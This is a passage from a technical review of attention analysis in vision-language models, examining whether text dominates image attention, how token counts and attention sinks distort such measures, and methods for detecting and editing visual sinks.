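"Text" includes the system prompt (the fixed introductory text) and chat markers as well as the question, so high attention to text does not necessarily mean high attention to the question. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) reports that the system prompt received 85% of the attention in deep layers. The paper also introduced attention efficiency, the average attention received per token, which was 472 times higher for the system prompt than for the image. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) also found that more than 90% of attention went to text, mostly to special tokens with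 little meaning. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the image with noise or removed it.

A few such tokens can account for most of a high MDI. Suppose one of LLaVA's 117 text tokens received half of all the attention in the last two layers. The other text tokens would share about 22%, and excluding that one token would lower the MDI from 12.4 to 3.8. Reporting separate figures for the system prompt, the question and the image avoids this problem.

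### What copying the tokens shows

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of token count by keeping the text prompt fixed and repeating the non-text tokens 5 or 10 times, which adds tokens but no new content. For Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes sound and text, the MDI in the last two layers rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with five copies and 8.70 with ten. For ChatTS, which reads time series, it rose from 3.52 to 9.28 and 16.25. They attribute the increase to attention dilution.

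Dilution can't have this effect in a single head, because copies with the same scores as the originals lower all the weights by the same factor. With ten copies, audio's total share would rise from 49% to 91%, but the MDI would remain 1.16.

The published results look different. Rearranging the definitions gives the non-text share as

$$A_I = \frac{\text{AEI} - 1}{\text{MDI} - 1},$$

where $A_I$ now stands for audio. With the published AEIs of 4.31 and 5.09, audio's share is about 58% with five copies and 53% with ten. These estimates are rough because of the different averaging. An estimate from the AEI and the token counts gives up to 72% for ten copies, but the paper's tables disagree on whether the original audio had 80 or about 123 tokens. By any of these estimates, the audio as a whole received at least as much attention after copying as before, even though the index moved sharply toward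 text.

One possible reason is that the copies got lower scores than the originals, since they occupy new positions and their vectors can change after the first layer. Another is that heads specialise. Suppose the prompt has equal numbers of text and audio tokens, one head puts 99% of its attention on text, and another puts 99% on audio. The MDI of their average attention is 1. If each audio token then appears ten times with unchanged scores, the text shares of the two heads become 91% and 0.1%, and the MDI of the average rises to 8.3, even though neither head has changed its preference between a given text token and a given audio token.

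The experiment therefore shows that an MDI averaged over heads can depend strongly on the number of tokens even when the content stays the same. It does not show that the model came to rely more on text, and the replication results include no accuracy figures that could settle this. The same caution applies to the highest value in the study's main results, an MDI of 157.5 for VideoLLaMA3-7B. That model had about 2,300 video tokens and 15 text tokens per question, and the video received 50.9% of the attention.

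GraphGPT, which reads encoded graphs, is an exception in the study because its graph tokens initially received more attention each than its text tokens. Using ten copies of the graph tokens raised its MDI from 0.20 to 1.35, which means that text tokens then received more attention each. But the AEI and token counts imply that the graph tokens' total share of attention rose from 14% to about 19%.

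Removing image tokens has the opposite effect on the MDI. Wu and colleagues deleted 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, either at random or by methods that keep the tokens that receive the most attention.

| Image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B | MDI, last two layers | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 3.49 | 30.29% |
| 10%, chosen by FastV | 3.51 | 33.35% |
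| 10%, chosen by FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.70% |

All three methods lowered the MDI by the same amount, but random deletion also lowered accuracy by about three points. On video questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, deleting half the video tokens at random lowered the MDI from 524 to 314 and accuracy from 61% to 58%. Keeping the half that received the most attention instead gave an MDI of 272 and an accuracy of 64%. A lower MDI is therefore not evidence that a model uses the image better. In LLaVA, the image's total share of attention also fell from 28% to roughly 13% after compression, so someone looking only at totals would have concluded that the model had become more text-biased.

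### Differences in the scores

Token counts do not explain why a single head would prefer text. *MaLoRA* (2025) attributes this preference to the keys. If a model's image keys and text keys lie in different regions of the key space, queries may match text keys better whatever the image contains. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that queries should fit text keys better because they come from a backbone that learned on text first.

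Within one head, the natural logarithm of the MDI equals the text score minus the image score, where each group's score is the logarithm of the mean of its tokens' exponentiated scores. An MDI of 12.4 requires a difference of 2.5. Copying tokens without changing their scores does not change this difference, so measuring it in each head would separate a preference in the scores from the effect of the number of tokens.

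Zhang and colleagues used a less informative measure, the average score before the softmax. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this average was about 2.5 times as high for text tokens as for image tokens. But this ratio can change without any change in attention. Scores of 5 and 2 have a ratio of 2.5, and adding 10 to both lowers the ratio to 1.25 while leaving the softmax weights the same. They also added up the raw scores over all text and all image tokens to rule out an effect of token count, although they acknowledge for LLaVA-1.6-7B that such sums have no clear interpretation because scores can be negative. The size of the ratio means little, although text tokens did have higher average scores in every layer.

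### Whether the index is high when the image matters

Wu and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B has a high MDI mainly on questions it can answer from the text, in which case a high MDI might be harmless. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions by MDI, divided them into five equal groups, and compared accuracy with and without the image. In the group with the lowest MDI, accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. In the group with the highest MDI, it was 30% with the image and 10% without it. They conclude that the model attends least to images on the questions that most require them.

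The reported accuracies are all multiples of five percentage points. The paper does not state the group sizes, but groups of 20 questions would produce this pattern, since each question would count for five points. With groups of that size, the gap would be one question in the lowest group and four in the highest, where six answers were correct against two. Even if the image never turned a right answer into a wrong one in the highest group, a two-sided test on those four questions would give a p-value of 0.125. The paper has no error bars. The result is weak evidence for a trend, but it is a reason to repeat the test on more questions.

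Question length could also explain the trend. LLaVA always uses 576 image tokens, so with the same attention shares, a shorter prompt has a higher MDI. If text receives 60% of the attention, the MDI is 14.4 for a prompt with 60 text tokens and 2.9 for one with 300. Answering short questions such as "What is shown here?" may also depend more on the image than answering long ones that describe the problem in words. The trend could then appear even if the model always split its attention between text and image in the same proportions. Comparing questions of similar length would test this.

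It is also unclear which layers the groups are based on. The highest MDI of any question in the five groups is 15.6, which is also the published average for the last two layers. An average can't equal the maximum unless every question has the same value, so the groups must be based on other layers or a different calculation.

### Attention to the image across layers

Published results disagree on how attention to the image changes with depth. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* reports that it is already very low after the first two layers. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) describes a sharp decay with depth as well documented but cites only one 2024 study in support. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends mainly to text in its shallow layers and increasingly to the image in deeper ones. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis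 (2026) found that Qwen3-VL's attention to the image peaks in the middle layers and is much weaker in early and late ones.

The choice between total and per-token attention cannot explain this disagreement. A prompt has the same number of image and text tokens in every layer, so the image's share, its RAPT and the MDI must agree on whether attention to the image rises or falls from one layer to another.

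The choice of layers explains more of the disagreement between studies. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 give the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 attend strongly to a few regions. A study that compares the first layers with all the later ones will therefore find a decline in attention to the image, while one that compares layers 6 to 11 with layers 16 to 26 will find an increase. The shares Wu and colleagues measured are compatible with this pattern for LLaVA.

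| Model | Image's share of input tokens | First two layers | Middle two layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83% | 82.5% | 40.5% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97% (doubtful) | 95.1% | 65.2% | 54.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 82% | 28.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |

In LLaVA's first two layers, the image tokens' share of attention is almost the same as their share of the prompt's tokens. Attention spread evenly over the prompt would produce the same result, so the high share in these layers may only reflect the number of image tokens.

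The trend can also reverse between models. In Kimi-VL, with the same benchmark and method, the image's share of attention nearly doubled from the first layers to the last. This contradicts the MDIs in the paper's main results, which rise with depth from 2.27 to 3.78 to 28.39 and so suggest growing text dominance. MDIs calculated from the per-token averages in the appendix are about 8.5, 3.9 and 2.8. The published 28.39 may have a misplaced decimal point, but that would not explain the 2.27 for the first layers. The AEI for Kimi-VL falls with depth, which agrees with the appendix.

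The query token also differs between the studies. Liu and colleagues measured attention as the model predicted a one-token answer, while Wu and colleagues averaged it over all the tokens of LLaVA's answers, which had a mean length of about 68 tokens. Image attention usually falls as an answer grows longer, as *IKOD* reports. Sammani and Deligiannis found that in all eight models they tested, it peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell. Averaging over a long answer could therefore hide a rise in image attention in the deeper layers that is clear at the first token.

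Part of this fall comes from measuring the share against a different total. Wu and colleagues leave out attention to the answer generated so far and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, include it and average over all layers. They conclude that Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL give relatively little attention to image tokens. If 40% of all attention went to the answer so far, an image share of 54.4% by Wu and colleagues' method would be 33% with that attention included. Sengupta and colleagues also used a different task, counting objects.

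The effect of the task is clearest within a single model. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) studies VILA-U, which can describe and generate images. Attention to image tokens fell sharply with depth when the model described an image but stayed high when it generated one. During generation, though, the output tokens are image tokens that attend to earlier parts of the new image, so the two results involve different kinds of attention.

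The disagreement over LLaVA-1.5-7B probably comes mostly from the choice of layers and query token, but results for Kimi-VL and VILA-U show that the model and task also matter. None of these studies varies one factor at a time. To settle the question for one model, a researcher could plot attention at each layer, separately for the first answer token and later ones, using the same prompts and denominator.

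### What low attention means for the answer

A layer may depend on the image even if its attention to the image is low. Sammani and Deligiannis tested this by removing all image tokens from the last layers of each model before generation began. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers.

| Benchmark | All image tokens kept | Removed from last 5 layers | Last 10 | Last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
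| WeMath | 72.3% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 52.1% |
| LogicVista | 50.9% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| HallusionBench | 73.8% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 68.9% |

On WeMath and HallusionBench, the last five layers did not need direct access to the image, as their weak attention to it suggested. On LogicVista, a set of logic puzzles with images, removing this access from the last ten layers lowered the score by 11 points. Removing it from the last 15 layers caused large losses, which is consistent with attention to the image peaking in the middle of the network.

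They also removed the image from all layers partway through the answer. Although attention to the image had usually peaked within the first few tens of tokens, removing it after 50 tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista from 51.6% to 27.9%. Removing it after 300 tokens still lowered accuracy by 4 points. On some benchmarks, many answers are finished within 100 or 200 tokens, so removing the image after that doesn't affect them, and models can seem to no longer need it. On HallusionBench, removing the image from Qwen3-VL-8B after 200 tokens reduced the prompt by an average of only 1.3%. (This figure counts only answers that ran past 200 tokens without becoming longer than before.) Accuracy there did not change, but that is weak evidence about long answers.

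A late layer can also get image content indirectly, from text tokens that attended to the image earlier. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that query tokens compress visual information and that early and late layers are largely redundant for it. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that one-token answers were fairly robust when the model stopped processing image tokens early, but longer outputs needed those tokens through more of the network.

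### Measured contributions of image and text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured the two inputs without using attention weights. Their method, MM-SHAP, masks different sets of input tokens and records how the probability of the output changes. From these changes it estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each token, which is the token's average effect when added to different subsets of the others. The text contribution is then

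$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}.$$

They divided the image into about as many patches as the text had tokens, usually 36, so that neither input would contribute more just because it had more tokens. They tested four 7-billion-parameter models on 100 examples from each dataset. The table gives the text contribution on VQA, a set of questions about photographs.

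| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

For answers, text contributed most in every model. Results were similar on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. Unlike attention shares, these numbers come from interventions, so they are better evidence that the output depended on the text. But a high text contribution does not mean that the model ignored the image, because the text includes the question, and the model cannot do the task without it.

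A simplified version of the bus example shows why. It has only two inputs, the whole question and the whole photograph. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "red", a probability of 0.9 with both inputs, 0.3 with the question alone, and 0.05 with the photograph alone or with neither. Adding the question raises the probability by 0.25 without the photograph and by 0.85 with it, so the question's Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Adding the photograph raises the probability by 0 without the question and by 0.6 with it, so the photograph's Shapley value is 0.30. The text contribution is 0.55 out of 0.85, or about 65%, even though adding the photograph to the question triples the probability of "red".

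Attention shares do not match these contributions. BakLLaVA, which uses the LLaVA-1.5 architecture with a different language model, had a text contribution of 87% on VQA. In LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, text received 17.5% of the attention in the first two layers and 71.6% in the last two. The numbers are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ, but an analyst who looked only at the first two layers would have concluded that the image mattered more than the text.

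Image attention falls as an answer grows longer, but Parcalabescu and Frank found that the image contributed more to explanations than to short answers. For explanations given after the answer, the increase was 24 points in BakLLaVA and 28 in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, but only 2 in mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four models. The way Parcalabescu and Frank combine tokens may account for some of the increase. They average each input token's positive and negative contributions over all the output tokens before taking the absolute value. If a word makes one part of an explanation more likely and another part less likely, its contributions can therefore cancel out, which can't happen in a one-token answer.

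A simpler removal test by Zhang and colleagues allows a direct comparison with attention in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave it 232 science questions, each with an image and a written hint. It answered 92.7% correctly with both, 81.9% without the hint and 68.1% without the image. Removing the image therefore lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points and removing the hint by about 11, although text tokens had higher average attention scores than image tokens in every layer on the same questions.

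## Finding and removing attention sinks

In Qwen3-VL-8B, about three quarters of the attention from the question goes to the first token of the prompt, whatever the question is. A token that draws a lot of attention regardless of the question is called an attention sink. Sinks among the text tokens raise the text's share of attention, and sinks among the image tokens produce bright spots unrelated to the question on heat maps. An analyst has to find both kinds before interpreting attention shares or heat maps.

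### Why text models have sinks

A query's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token in the prompt is relevant to what the head does. A widely discussed explanation of attention sinks is that the surplus weight collects on a few uninformative tokens, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

An attention sink can act as a default that a strong match overrides. Suppose a head copies colour words to the nouns they describe, the prompt has 64 tokens, and the first token is the sink. For a query with no matching colour word, the first token scores 6 and all the others score 0, so the softmax gives the first token e^6/(e^6 + 63), or 86% of the attention. If its value vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 1, the head's output can be at most 0.18 long, so the head adds little to the residual stream. If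 the word "red" scores 9 for another query and the other scores stay the same, "red" gets 95% of the attention and the sink gets 5%.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator tokens receive large attention weights but have short value vectors. Some models add 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as adding a permanent extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros.

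The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it and its key does not depend on the rest of the prompt. Su and colleagues report that it gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. But in the ten VLMs that *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* compares, the sink's position depends on the backbone. The sink is the first token in Qwen3 and Mistral, a newline in the system prompt in Qwen2.5, and the turn marker just after the beginning-of-sequence token in Gemma-4.

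One detection rule in Su and colleagues' survey adds up the attention each token receives from all queries and flags tokens whose total is more than $\tau$ times the average. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is also 1. With $\tau = 1{,}000$, the survey's example value, no token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify, so the rule would find no sinks in LLaVA's usual prompts. A low $\tau$ would flag early tokens that have high totals only because of the causal mask. Counting only the attention from the question's tokens avoids this.

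### Visual sinks in LLaVA

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that the maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B for different words, such as "knife" and "cup", had bright spots at the same irrelevant places. The vectors at these places had extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions, known as massive activations. The beginning-of-sequence token, which is a text sink in the backbone, has them in the same dimensions. For a LLaMA-2-7B backbone these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if

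$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m^2}} \ge 20,$$

where $x$ is the token's vector on entering the layer, $D$ is the vector's length in numbers, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of sink dimensions. With $D = 4{,}096$, a token passes if a single number accounts for at least 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length. An average number accounts for 0.02%.

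Blocking attention from text tokens to the visual sinks had little effect on LLaVA's performance, but blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. The sinks also contributed less to the text tokens' residual streams than other image tokens did, despite having higher attention weights. Most of the sinks were in the background of the photograph.

Since the sinks seemed to waste attention, Kang and colleagues moved some of it to the rest of the image. They use only heads that put at least 20% of their attention on the image and most of that on tokens other than sinks. In these heads, they take a fraction $p = 0.6$ of the attention from all sinks, including text sinks, and divide it among the other image tokens in proportion to their weights:

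$$\Omega = p \sum_{j \in \text{sinks}} a_{ij}, \qquad a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + \Omega\, \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{u \in \text{other image tokens}} a_{iu}}$$

For example, a head may put 0.4 of its attention on a text sink, 0.1 on a visual sink, 0.4 on other image tokens and 0.1 on other text. The method frees 60% of the 0.5 on the two sinks, or 0.3, which raises the other image tokens from 0.4 to 0.7. If the bus had 0.08, it now has 0.14.

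In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA and from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the gains were 0.2 and 2.3 points. Without head selection, LLaVA could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. Kang and colleagues chose the selection threshold separately for each type of benchmark, which may account for part of the smaller gains.

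The gains don't show that attention to visual sinks is harmful, because much of the moved attention can come from text sinks. The method also multiplies the weights of all non-sink image tokens by the same factor, so their ranking within a single head doesn't change.

### Detecting sinks by their keys

Massive activations identify sinks in some model families but not in others. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* looks for a sign that works in all of them. It uses V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. Boxes mark the objects the questions are about and cover 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens.

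One method computes each image token's share of in-image attention, $r_j$, by averaging the attention the token receives over all heads and question tokens, then dividing by the total for the image. It defines a visual sink as a token outside the box with at least 100 times the uniform share, so $n r_j \ge 100$, where $n$ is the number of image tokens.

The share of in-image attention a token must receive to count as a sink depends on $n$. A V\* photograph has about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so a sink needs only 3%. In LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 image tokens, it would need 17%, and with fewer than 100 image tokens no token could qualify. Sink counts are therefore hard to compare between models unless their token counts are similar.

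The table gives each model's results at the layer where its sinks hold the largest share of attention, excluding the first quarter of the network. The last two columns show the effect of the key edit described below. "Top token on target" is the fraction of photographs in which the image token with the most attention lies in the target box, averaged over several layers.

| Model | Backbone | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Top token on target, before and after edit | Accuracy, before and after edit |
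|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% | 28% → 23% | 68% → 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% | 60% → 59% | 64% → 61% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 59% (almost no edit) | 70% → 71% |
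| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% | 0% → 0% | 44% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 36% |

The researchers call a model sink-bearing if its sinks hold more than 15% of the in-image attention, which is true of seven of the ten. In those seven, they compared ways of telling sinks from other image tokens without using attention weights. The best was the centered cosine between a token's key $k_j$ and the key $k_t$ of the text sink:

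$$\tilde c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar k)\cdot(k_t - \bar k)}{\lVert k_j - \bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_t - \bar k\rVert}$$

Subtracting the mean image key $\bar k$ removes whatever all the image keys have in common. A value of 1 means the two keys differ from the mean in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. The median for sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00 in the four full-attention models that had sinks, and between 0.56 and 0.87 in Gemma-4. Other image tokens had values close to 0.

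AUC, the probability that a random sink scores higher than a random non-sink token, was at least 0.99 in all seven models. When tokens were scored instead by the length of their hidden-state vectors, a measure related to massive activations, AUC fell as low as 0.25 in Gemma-4-E2B, which is worse than chance.

When sinks are this rare, a ranking with an AUC of 0.99 can still identify them poorly. Among the roughly 1,080 image tokens in Gemma-4, that AUC allows about ten ordinary tokens to rank above a typical sink. For each photograph, the researchers selected as many top-ranked tokens as there were sinks. At least 95% of the selected tokens were sinks in the four full-attention models, but only 7% were in Gemma-4-E2B.

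They also tested whether the direction of a sink's key causes the attention it receives, using 20 photographs and the four models that have sinks and use full attention. In the three models with a Qwen3 backbone, removing the part of a sink's key that points along the text sink's key reduced the sinks' share of attention to zero. Removing a random direction hardly changed it. When eight random image tokens were given the text sink's key, they received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention in all four models.

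In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by copying the text sink's key or value to another prompt token. In all four VLMs they tested, copying the key greatly raised the attention to that token, while copying the value had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the key raised the token's share of all attention from about 0.02% to at least 3%.

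### The key edit

The edit in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* changes only the keys of image tokens whose centered cosine is above 0.5. With $\hat u$ as the text sink's key scaled to length 1, each of these keys becomes

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j \cdot \hat u - \operatorname{median}_{u \in \text{image}}(k_u \cdot \hat u)\big)\,\hat u .$$

This edit sets the key's component along $\hat u$ to the median for the image and leaves the rest of the key, the value and all queries unchanged. Suppose a sink's key has a component of 6 along $\hat u$, the median is 0.2, and the query's component is 1.5 after division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The edit lowers the sink's score by 1.5 × 5.8 = 8.7, which divides its attention weight relative to any unedited token by $e^{8.7}$, or about 6,000.

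The researchers set the component to the median instead of zero because Pixtral's image keys mostly point away from the text sink. A component of zero would still stand out among those keys, and setting it to zero only halved the sink's attention. The researchers don't change a layer if more than 2% of its image tokens pass the 0.5 threshold.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit lowered the largest share of attention on any single image token from 25% to 4%. The image token with the most attention was on the target in 47% of photographs, up from none. The model gave the same answer as before to 99% of the questions. In the four models that had sinks and used full attention, accuracy changed by at most three points.

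Choosing a different layer can help as much as editing the keys. In the unedited Qwen3-VL-8B, the top image token lay on the target in 80% of photographs at the best layer, near the middle of the network. Sinks dominate soon after that layer and persist until the second-to-last layer. *SAGE* (2026) likewise reports that attention in a VLM's middle layers changes with the prompt, while attention in its early and final layers concentrates on nearly the same image regions for different prompts.

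Finding the best layer requires labelled boxes, though, and a slightly later one can be much worse. When the researchers averaged layers 18 and 21 of 36 and cut out the window with the most attention, that window contained the centre of the target in 90% of cases with the edit and 22% without it. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, the figure was 91% with or without the edit.

The edit hardly changed how much attention the target received. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the freed attention mostly went to the text sink, whose average share rose from 57% to 67%. The paper concludes that visual sinks "borrow" their attention from the text sink, but softmax would produce much of this effect anyway. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the text sink, 0.2 on visual sinks, 0.02 on the bus and 0.18 elsewhere, removing the visual sinks divides all the other weights by 0.8, so the text sink rises to 0.75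 and the bus only to 0.025. The experiments with keys are better evidence for a link between the two kinds of sink.

The researchers also tried moving the sinks' attention to other image tokens, following Kang and colleagues' *See What You Are Told*. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention on the target by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed about the same. This seems to conflict with the gains in Kang's paper, but the researchers didn't move the text sink's attention, selected heads differently, and used different models and benchmarks.

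In Qwen3-VL-2B, however, the edit lowered accuracy by 7 points on V\* and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench, another test with large photographs. The way it moved some keys at layer 2 created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought V\* accuracy back to 65%, compared with 66% in a second run without the edit.

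Removing a few sinks also leaves some of their influence. Zhu and colleagues found that the keys of ordinary image and question tokens have components along or against the text sink's key. Enlarging a component along it raised the token's attention on average, and enlarging one against it lowered the token's attention. Some differences between ordinary tokens on a cleaned map may therefore come from this shared direction instead of a match with the question.

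Zhu and colleagues then shrank these components in all keys while the model generated its answer. Mean accuracy on nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but by less than one point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Part of the large gain may have come from helping the model finish its answers, since unfinished and ambiguous answers counted as wrong. On VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about spatial relations, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy was 42.6% before the edit, which is worse than guessing, and 53.4% after it.

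### The backbone's role and the Gemma-4 exception

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models. Visual sinks receive 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B, which uses Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses Qwen3. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* presents this difference as the clearest evidence that sinks come from the language model.

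The comparison makes it unlikely that the encoder alone determines whether a VLM has strong sinks, but it covers only one pair of models, which also differ in training and system prompt. The backbone family alone does not determine this either, since the 2-billion-parameter models with a Qwen3 backbone had few or weak sinks.

Gemma-4 has sinks for another reason. They appear in its sliding-window layers, where the question is too far from the start of the prompt to attend to the text sink. The researchers reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261 so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The text before the image then received 37–49% of the question's attention in these layers, and the image's share fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Some of that fall must come from having fewer image tokens, but attention on the strongest image token also fell by a factor of three to five, and having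 fewer tokens would by itself have made it rise.

The sinks also differ in how much they contribute to the output. In the four sink-bearing models with full attention, their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as those of typical image tokens and point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's value. At the layers where they hold 29% to 77% of the in-image attention, their contribution is only 3% to 16% as long as the heads' full output. In Gemma-4, the sinks have values of ordinary length, and their contribution is at least as long as the full output. (It can be longer because other contributions partly cancel it.)

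Gemma-4's layers therefore use the vectors at their visual sinks, but it is less clear how much the final answer depends on them. On V\*, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit was 0.531 for Gemma-4-12B, compared with about 0.001 to 0.004 for the four full-attention models. On the smaller HR-Bench set, it was only 0.002 for Gemma-4-12B. The researchers have not explained this difference. The edit also doesn't clean Gemma-4's maps, so they read two of its global layers instead, where image sinks are rare.

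### What visual sinks carry

Some researchers find useful content in visual sinks. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, trace some of these sinks to the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder's output vectors have a norm below 60 for most image tokens but above 100 for three to five of them. The language model gives these three to five encoder sinks about seven times as much attention as ordinary image tokens. Their massive activations are in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, while those of the language model's own sinks are in two other dimensions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, also distinguish visual sinks that emerge in the vision encoder from those that emerge in the language model.

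To find out what encoder sinks contain, Luo and colleagues blocked attention to image tokens in the backbone, so that each token's vector passed through the layers without information from the others. They then recorded which words each vector predicted at the end. Across 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, encoder sinks were strongly associated with the main object, and other image tokens much less so.

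In another test, on 600 questions, the model received either only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens. With only the sinks, it did well on questions about the overall content of simple images. On questions about details of complex images, removing the sinks improved the results.

Attempts to exploit this have had mixed results. Luo and colleagues moved the encoder sinks to the front of the image tokens, where the rest of the image can attend to them. Across four models, the published gains in average accuracy on four benchmarks range from 0.02 to 0.42 points. The largest gain, for Phi-3.5-Vision, appears to be an arithmetic error, because the model's four scores average 65.79 before the change and 65.71 after it. Training separate projectors for sinks and other tokens, with a module that weights the two groups, raised the average of one 3-billion-parameter model from 48.6 to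 54.3, but that of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA only from 56.55 to 56.59.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) gives a different account of where sinks come from. It finds that the language model backbone largely ignores the encoder's sinks and that its own visual sinks are different tokens. The vectors of these tokens already have a similarity above 0.95 across different images when they enter the backbone, before they attract much attention. Tokens this similar across images can carry little information about any particular image. But the finding also means that the encoder and projector already distinguish them from other tokens, even if it is the backbone that turns them into sinks.

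Much of the dispute over content probably comes from using the same name for different tokens. Luo and colleagues' encoder sinks receive about 6.5 times the uniform share of in-image attention, far below the 100 times that *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* requires. Luo and colleagues also report that encoder sinks have no massive activations in the dimensions that Kang and colleagues check in *See What You Are Told*. The masking test in that paper may therefore have left most encoder sinks in place. Its redistribution method may even have strengthened them, since it gives more of the freed attention to tokens that already have more.

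The choice of benchmark also affects the conclusion. V\* and HR-Bench contain questions about small details, for which Luo and colleagues would expect encoder sinks to be useless or harmful. Unchanged accuracy there is good evidence that the strongest sinks carry little information about the details, but it is weak evidence about whether they help with questions such as "What kind of place is this?" A more direct test would be to remove each kind of sink separately from the same model and measure accuracy on both kinds of question.

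### A procedure for analysts

To find the text sink, an analyst can start with a layer near the middle of the network that attends to the whole prompt and look for the text token that receives the most attention from the question. The results should include the sink's position and attention share, along with the image's share calculated with and without the sink.

To find visual sinks, the analyst computes $n r_j$, the multiple of the uniform share, for each image token in each layer and lists the highest values. The list also includes $r_j$ because the multiple depends on the number of tokens. A token with high attention is not necessarily a sink. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above 100 times the uniform share lay on the target, and deleting them from the map reduced the percentage of photographs whose top token was on the target from 62% to 50%.

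Asking an unrelated question about the same photograph helps separate the two cases. In the models tested in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, switching to a generic prompt left the set of sinks in late layers mostly the same. Of the sink tokens found in either run, 73% to 92% were found in both. A large object might also receive high attention for every question, so the centered cosine with the text sink's key is a useful second check. Measuring the length of each token's weighted value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, then shows whether the sink contributes much to the output.

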